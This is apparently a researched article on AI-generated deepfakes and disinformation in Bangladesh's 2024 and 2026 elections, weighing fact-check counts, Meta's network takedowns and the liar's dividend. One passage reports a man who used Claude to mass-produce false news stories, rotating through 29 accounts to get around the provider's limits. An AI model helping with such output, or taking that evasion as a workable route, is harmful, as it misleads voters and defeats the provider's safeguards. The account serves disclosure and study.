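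Three of the 157 (1.9 per cent) were deepfakes. Ordinary videos made up 71.9 per cent and were typically old or unrelated footage with a new voiceover or a sensational thumbnail. Images accounted for 14 per cent, many of them forged photocards and circulars, and text for 12.1 per cent. Aman found similar material in his review. Some people shared pictures of long queues from local elections in 2021 to make the vote look successful, while others shared old videos of ballot fraud to make it look rigged. Forgers attributed praise for the election to President Biden and the American ambassador, and other false statements described Washington as rejecting it.

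Over 43 per cent of the items targeted government bodies, above all the Election Commission, with rumours that it was postponing or cancelling the vote. Another 24 per cent targeted the Awami League and almost 22 per cent the opposition parties, chiefly the BNP. Most of the AI clips described above hurt the opposition, so they are not representative of the campaign's disinformation as a whole. An item's "target" here is whoever it was about, so a false report that the army was about to take over counts as targeting a government body, even if its writer was trying to frighten or encourage someone else.

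The figure of three deepfakes is doubtful. Rahman and colleagues do not name them, and at least four known deepfakes appeared during the period they studied: the Gaza clip, the one of Harun and the two false withdrawals. Some of the fact-checks may have come out after polling day, when the sample had closed, or the researchers may have counted the two withdrawals as one item. Dismislab, which exposed the Nigar video, was not among the four organisations whose fact-checks they used. The count is so small that including one more deepfake would raise the share by a third, though only to 2.5 per cent. The clips of Roy and Khan and the Edward broadcast fall outside the period.

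A sample of fact-checks can miss fakes. Fact-checkers mostly take up what is already spreading widely, and they can only debunk what they notice and are able to disprove. A very good deepfake could have passed as genuine and so never entered the sample. Rahman and colleagues report that several fake recordings of politicians' phone calls were circulating on Facebook, but they left them out because no fact-checker had taken them up. They don't say whether AI produced these recordings. A low count of AI fakes is least reliable for audio, because a cloned voice has no lips or hands to check for errors.

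The sample also counts a post seen by a few hundred people the same as one that reached a million, so 1.9 per cent of the items could be a much larger or smaller share of what Bangladeshis watched. The political balance may be skewed as well. Critics said the Cyber Security Act gave the government draconian powers over online dissent, and organisations working under it may have found it safer to debunk attacks on the authorities than attacks on the opposition. This is a guess that the study does not test.

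Observers at the time mostly agreed that AI was marginal. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told Parkin that its use for disinformation was "still at an experimentation level" and that most fakes were made with conventional editing. But Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute said in TechRadar's *Bangladesh elections* that AI misinformation and attacks on female politicians had "dominated the lead-up". The fakes of Roy and Farhana fit her description, and the FactWatch count starts too late to include that summer. Still, no published count shows AI dominating any part of the campaign, and her remark is more convincing as a judgement about which fakes were most vicious than about how many there were.

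### Whether the boycott kept the numbers down

Sumon Rahman blamed the boycott for the shortage. He told BOOM that there was little investment in deepfakes because "the competition lost its momentum" once the opposition pulled out. In their study, Rahman and colleagues argue that everyone could predict the result, so there was little point in spending money to change voters' minds, and partisans focused instead on defaming each other and raising alarms about foreign or military intervention. Defamation and intervention each made up 32.4 per cent of the items. The researchers admit that this explanation goes a little beyond what their data can support.

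The two false withdrawals support this explanation. The national outcome was settled, but in Gaibandha-1 and Bogura-2 the Awami League had stood aside and an independent had a real chance. Those are the two constituencies where someone made deepfakes of candidates, as one would expect if forgers target races where votes can still affect the result.

The Gaza and Harun clips fit this explanation less easily. The Gaza clip discredited the leader of the boycott and the Harun clip called on people to join it, so propagandists on both sides still had something to fight over. Known AI fakes also kept appearing after November, although there are too few to establish a trend.

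Comparison with other countries weakens the argument further. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. His list includes Bangladesh, but also India, Indonesia, Britain and the United States, where the main parties competed in earnest. If AI fakes were rare in those countries too, their rarity in Bangladesh doesn't need a special explanation.

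Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and Clegg's figure is not directly comparable with the Bangladeshi one. His total covers misinformation on every subject, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted only items about the election, which would push their percentage up. He also gives no breakdown by country. Still, even after generous allowance for these problems, there is no sign that Bangladesh had unusually few deepfakes for a 2024 election.

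The BNP's boycott may have lowered the demand for fakes of every kind, but the poor quality of AI tools better explains why so few of the fakes used AI. Dhaka Tribune reported that AI-generated content made up 16 per cent of the disinformation in the February 2026 election. The BNP took part in that election, but the tools had also changed by then. Prothom Alo noted that AI was less advanced and less accessible at the start of 2024. In 2023, a forger who wanted to invent a quote from a politician could make a stiff talking photograph or a fake photocard. The photocard took minutes to make and looked exactly like a real one.

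## Who was behind such material, and later fakes of Rahman

Parkin wrote that pro-government news outlets and influencers had promoted the AI disinformation he found in late 2023, but he did not say who made the Gaza video.

Anonymous sources in Bangladesh told The Diplomat that government agencies, pro-government journalists and some young technology entrepreneurs had teamed up to spread disinformation, and that this had become a business. They said the same people hacked or shut down opponents' Facebook accounts. Mustafa Jabbar, a former telecommunications minister, had admitted on television that a group working for the government could do that. None of the sources connected the people they described to a particular deepfake.

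Qadaruddin Shishir, a fact-check editor at the news agency AFP, told the magazine that in seven years of fact-checking he had found that the government, the ruling party and their associates dominated political disinformation and had spent thousands of dollars promoting it on Facebook. He added that groups affiliated with the opposition spread it too.

In December 2018, just before the previous election, Facebook removed nine pages and six accounts that imitated news outlets and attacked the opposition. It linked them to people associated with the government. In September 2023, three months before the Gaza clip, AFP exposed more than 700 articles published under the names of 35 fake experts. The articles praised the government's policies, and fierce criticism of Washington was a central theme. These precedents make a pro-government author for the clip more plausible, but the BNP had other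 enemies, and a lone partisan could have made it in an afternoon.

### Meta's findings in 2024

The most detailed evidence about an organised network came from Meta at the end of May 2024. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) announced that Meta had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages in Bangladesh for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for the coordinated use of fake accounts to mislead people about who is speaking. About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the pages. The five other new networks in the report each had at most about 20,000 page followers.

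The operators used fake accounts to run the pages. They presented some pages as fictitious news outlets, such as Dhaka Television and London Bangla News, and gave others the names of real Bangladeshi news organisations. A few pages used the BNP's name but carried attacks on the party. Many of the pages had counterparts on YouTube, X, TikTok and Telegram, as well as their own websites. The posts, mostly in Bengali, accused the BNP of corruption and pre-election violence and praised the government. The operators spent only about $60 on Facebook adverts, so paid promotion does not explain the size of the following.

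They also posted on a regular schedule, from 1 p.m. to 3 a.m. Bangladesh time, with a peak between 7 p.m. and midnight and a drop on Fridays, the weekly holiday. Franklin and colleagues call this a shift pattern. It fits The Diplomat's account of paid work, but unpaid enthusiasts also take Fridays off, and most people use Facebook in the evening.

Meta's investigators found links to "individuals associated with the Awami League party" and to the Centre for Research and Information (CRI), the party's research body. The investigators did not describe those links, explain how they had found them, or say that the party or the government had ordered or paid for the operation.

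Franklin and colleagues do not mention AI in their account of the Bangladeshi network, and they do not mention the Rahman video. They found that covert operations around the world were using AI to generate profile pictures, text and newsreaders, but that photorealistic fakes of politicians had not become a broader trend.

The network does have one connection to the AI content of the 2023 campaign. The assets Meta attributed to it include two web addresses, an X account and a YouTube channel belonging to BD Politico, the outlet that had posted the avatar "Edward" attacking American diplomats. If Meta was right about the network, people with ties to the ruling party's circle probably distributed at least one piece of AI disinformation before the election. No comparable evidence exists for the Gaza clip.

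The Awami League rejected the findings. Mohammad Ali Arafat, the state minister for information, told Prothom Alo (*Misleading information on Facebook, ‘affiliation’ with ruling party*, 2024) that Meta had not shown how the people behind the pages were involved with the party or CRI. This objection was fair, since outsiders have to take Meta's word for the link. He also complained that Meta had not said which of the pages' claims about the BNP were untrue. This was irrelevant, because Meta's rule concerns fake accounts and applies even if every post is accurate. Arafat then suggested that activists of the BNP and the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami were behind the report, but offered no evidence.

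In Dhaka Tribune's *Facebook removes coordinated fake accounts linked to Awami League* (2024), the party's office secretary, Biplab Barua, called the report politically biased and asked why it left out pages abroad that spread falsehoods about Awami League leaders. The coordinator of the party's web team, whose own X account was on Meta's list, made a similar complaint. Neither said who had run the 98 pages. Sumon Rahman, the fact-checker who led the FactWatch count, told Prothom Alo that he saw no political motive on Meta's part.

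TikTok also removed a Bangladeshi network of 2,358 accounts, according to Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024). The operators used invented personas to amplify partisan messages in Bengali and influence discussion of the election. TikTok did not name the operators, so its announcement is evidence that covert campaigning was common but adds little about who was responsible.

### One man and 29 accounts

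A 2026 case shows how much partisan material one person can produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fake-news operation that a man in Gaibandha District ran alone using Claude, the company's AI model. He wrote a program that asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The company counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about a hundred batches. Another script queued the finished videos for YouTube well in advance.

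He rotated through 29 accounts to get around Anthropic's limits, over about 16 months according to Manab Zamin's *আওয়ামী লীগের পক্ষে ভুয়া খবর ছড়ানোর নেটওয়ার্ক শনাক্ত, ২৯ অ্যাকাউন্ট বন্ধ* (2026). He planned to use livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to reach rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. He wanted the stories "hot and aggressive", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The stories all favoured the Awami League and smeared the BNP, Jamaat-e-Islami, the interim government and student leaders, for example as foreign agents.

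Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded him. Its investigators saw videos matching his output on several Bangladeshi channels, but no sign that the material had reached a wider audience.

A false claim that Abdullah Nahid Nigar had withdrawn from the election also circulated in Gaibandha, in January 2024. Nothing connects the two cases, and the dates Anthropic and Manab Zamin give would put the start of this operation after that election. The operation matters more as a warning against inferring who made videos from their content alone, since a viewer might have guessed that a party office was producing these.

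### The Zoom recording and the liar's dividend

On 17 March 2024, the BNP's spokesman, Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, told reporters that forgers had used AI to distort a speech Rahman had given to party members over Zoom. He said pro-government websites and media outlets were spreading the distorted version, and that someone was using it to extort money from BNP sympathisers at home and abroad. According to The Business Standard, he said there were also deepfakes of Gayeshwar Chandra Roy, a member of the party's standing committee. The only investigation he cited was by the BNP's own IT department.

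No independent test of the recording seems to exist. The OECD's international database of AI incidents has an entry on the claim, *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used to Extort and Discredit Bangladeshi Political Leaders*. The entry does not independently confirm the claim, because it rests on five news reports of Rizvi's allegations, all dated the day of his press conference. It classes the matter as an incident in which harm has occurred, but that assessment is labelled as AI-generated.

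Rizvi may have been right. Someone had made a fake of Rahman three months earlier, and fraudsters later laid new audio over genuine footage of him to sell an investment scheme. But a party embarrassed by an authentic recording could have said the same thing. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute had already warned of this "liar's dividend", the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist.

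The dividend depends on earlier fakes being real and well known. A proven forgery in December made it easier to believe an unproven claim of forgery in March. Rizvi cited Parkin's article to support his claim but overstated it, saying it had shown a pro-Awami League ring making deepfakes. Parkin had written about outlets and influencers promoting them.

Rizvi said that forgers had distorted a real speech. If so, a genuine version must have existed, and the BNP could have settled the question by publishing it next to the altered one. The Business Standard's report mentions no release of the Zoom recording. That doesn't make the claim false, and the party may have had good reason to keep an internal meeting private, but outsiders have only the BNP's word for it.

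### Rahman as candidate and prime minister

The politics around Rahman changed after Hasina fled in August 2024. He came home in December 2025 and led the BNP into the election of 12 February 2026 as the favourite. The Awami League could not take part.

Dhaka Tribune's *Bangla Fact* (2025) reported an analysis of political AI videos and images from July to September 2025, in which 68 per cent were about the exiled Awami League and 17 per cent about the BNP. The Awami League items were mostly favourable, and those about other parties were negative. The interim government backed BanglaFact, the fact-checking body that did the analysis. Awami League supporters were attacking that government, so BanglaFact had a reason to emphasise their output.

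By the 2026 election campaign, the BNP was the main subject of AI-manipulated content. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) reports a study of fact-checks that identified 72 cases of such content between December 2025 and February 2026. The study classed 47 of them as targeting the BNP, 13 as targeting Jamaat-e-Islami and six as targeting the Awami League.

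"Targeting" may be too strong a word for some of these fakes. One image showed Rahman digging a field with a spade beside a constituent, and others showed him shaking hands with children at events he never attended. Such pictures would help a candidate if people believed them, and a supporter could easily have made them. An AI video in which he appeared to ask for money while campaigning was more obviously hostile. The Daily Star's *'Flood' of disinformation, mostly from India, ahead of Bangladesh election* summarizes another of the newspaper's investigations, from January 2026, which found unofficial supporters of both Rahman's BNP and Jamaat-e-Islami flooding social media with manipulative content.

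The Facebook page with the best-documented audience was Uttorbongo Television, which had more than 90,000 followers and seven administrators in Bangladesh. Rabbi (2026), in *They look like voters. They’re AI*, reports that the fact-checking group Dismislab traced the page to 2021, when it was created as "Human Help". It had two other names before it became a supposed television channel. From mid-December 2025 it posted 35 videos of ordinary-looking people, including an elderly woman and a man presented as a Hindu voter, who praised Jamaat-e-Islami or attacked its rivals. Dismislab judged all 35 to be AI-generated or AI-edited.

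One clip attacking Rahman drew millions of views. Some commenters condemned him, while others said the video looked AI-generated. The page's most popular video, a 28-second clip of a fruit seller criticising the BNP, drew more than eight million views and tens of thousands of shares. These figures are far higher than any for the Gaza clip, although a few seconds of playback while scrolling can count as a view on Facebook.

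The technique also differed from that of 2023. The page's operators had an invented voter speak, so they did not need to imitate Rahman's face or voice. As with the newsreader Edward, there was no false quotation to deny, but viewers might wrongly conclude that ordinary Bangladeshis had turned against Rahman.

Dismislab published its reasons for calling the videos synthetic. Skin folds changed shape in mid-speech, lips did not match the words, and the Bengali letters on shop signs did not form words. Google's SynthID tool also detected a watermark, an invisible signal that some of Google's AI tools embed in their output. A watermark is stronger evidence than odd-looking skin, but it is present only if the forger used a tool that adds one. Rabbi's account does not show that Jamaat-e-Islami ran or paid for the page.

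Others used the family's name to collect personal details. A widely shared AI video appeared to show Rahman's daughter Zaima promising 20,000 taka through the payment service bKash to viewers who left their mobile numbers in the comments. Many did, which is clearer evidence of belief than an angry comment would be. Like the fake investment scheme, the video was probably made by people who wanted money and would have used any famous face.

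### AI's share of the 2026 campaign

In FactWatch's counts, deepfakes made up 1.9 per cent of election disinformation in 2023–24 (three of 157 cases), and AI-generated content made up 16 per cent in 2025–26 (about 15 of 94). The samples differ in several ways that could inflate the increase.

The earlier sample combined the work of four fact-checking organisations and ended on polling day. According to Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026), the later one consisted of cases that FactWatch debunked between 11 December 2025 and 17 February 2026, five days after the vote. The later sample therefore depends more on one organisation's choice of what to check.

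The categories also changed. The 2024 researchers sorted items by format and had a category for deepfakes, while the 2026 analysis sorted them by tactic and counted any AI-generated content. An AI picture of a politician in hospital would belong in the second count but might have gone under "images" in the first. The study in Global Voices shows how much the definition matters. It found 72 AI cases in roughly the same weeks, but it included photocards edited with AI and may also have drawn on more fact-checkers.

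Even so, AI's share almost certainly rose. If the first study had missed as many deepfakes as it found, the figure for 2023–24 would still be under 4 per cent. Dismislab's separate counts also support a figure in the teens for 2026. Asia News Network's *Misinformation in Bangladesh rose by 30 percent in 2025* reports Dismislab's estimate for that year as one in ten fact-checked items. Dismislab's *Bangladesh Misinformation Trends* (2026), based on nine fact-checking websites, puts the share at 15 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, which included the election.

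Unlike in 2024, an explicit rule covered this material. The 2025 code of conduct for parties and candidates prohibited the dishonest use of AI in election matters, including making or sharing false AI content to mislead voters or to defame candidates or other people. The chief election commissioner, AMM Nasir Uddin, warned of AI-generated falsehoods in a televised address on 12 December 2025 and said the authorities could act under existing laws.

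There is little sign that the code was enforced. Rabbi cites no penalty, even though Uttorbongo Television posted to an audience of millions throughout the period. A code for parties and candidates is hard to apply to an anonymous page. To punish Jamaat-e-Islami for the fruit seller, the commission would have had to show that the party was responsible for the page, and no one who looked at the Gaza clip has solved the same problem of attribution. Labelling by the platforms was no substitute, since most of the AI content that Abrar and Islam tracked that January had no label.

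### Since the election

Forgers continued to invent statements for Rahman after he became prime minister. In March 2026 a video circulated in which he seemed to say that Sheikh Hasina "is needed again to reform the nation". BSS's *AI-generated video falsely attributing remarks to PM Tarique Rahman identified* (2026) reported BanglaFact's finding that the statement was artificial and that he had never made it, but gave no view count. As in the December 2023 video, Rahman appears to concede his opponents' point. But now the state news agency and a public fact-checking body could deny the statement for him, and no court order stopped newspapers from printing his real words.

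Das, writing for Dismislab, found that Rahman appeared more often than anyone else in the political misinformation about individuals that fact-checkers examined in March. Between April and June, Dismislab counted 332 fabricated quotations involving political figures, 19 of them in Rahman's name. At least 146 of the 332 began as jokes on satirical Facebook pages, and other users then passed them on as news. People who write false quotations therefore do not always intend to deceive, and those who share the jokes without their context may do more harm than the writers.

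However, AI content's share of Dismislab's cases slipped to 14 per cent in that quarter, while the share of unaltered content, such as an old video with a false caption, rose from 62 to 80 per cent.

Rahman's press secretary, Saleh Shibli, gave a larger figure in October. He said there had been 410 false claims about the prime minister between January and September 2026, along with 118 about the BNP and 451 about the government, according to bdnews24.com's *প্রধানমন্ত্রীকে ঘিরে ৪১০টি অপতথ্য ছড়ানো হয়েছে; প্রেস সচিব* (2026). He attributed the numbers to a fact-checking organisation not named in the news report. These figures cover false claims of every kind, so they don't show how many used AI.

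That same month, many people online insisted that AI had made a photograph of Rahman and his wife with President Trump, citing similar pictures of Trump with other leaders as proof. The investigative outlet The Dissent checked those pictures and came to a different conclusion, according to a report that month by the broadcaster Ekushey TV. Asif Mahmud, a leader of the 2024 uprising, removed a post amid the confusion, the news site Dhaka Times reported on 4 October. If the photograph was genuine, as The Dissent's check suggests, the liar's dividend worked against Rahman. His critics could dismiss a real meeting with an American president because Bangladeshis had seen so many false pictures of Rahman.

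The army also warned of AI-generated disinformation spreading on social media on 1 December 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026).
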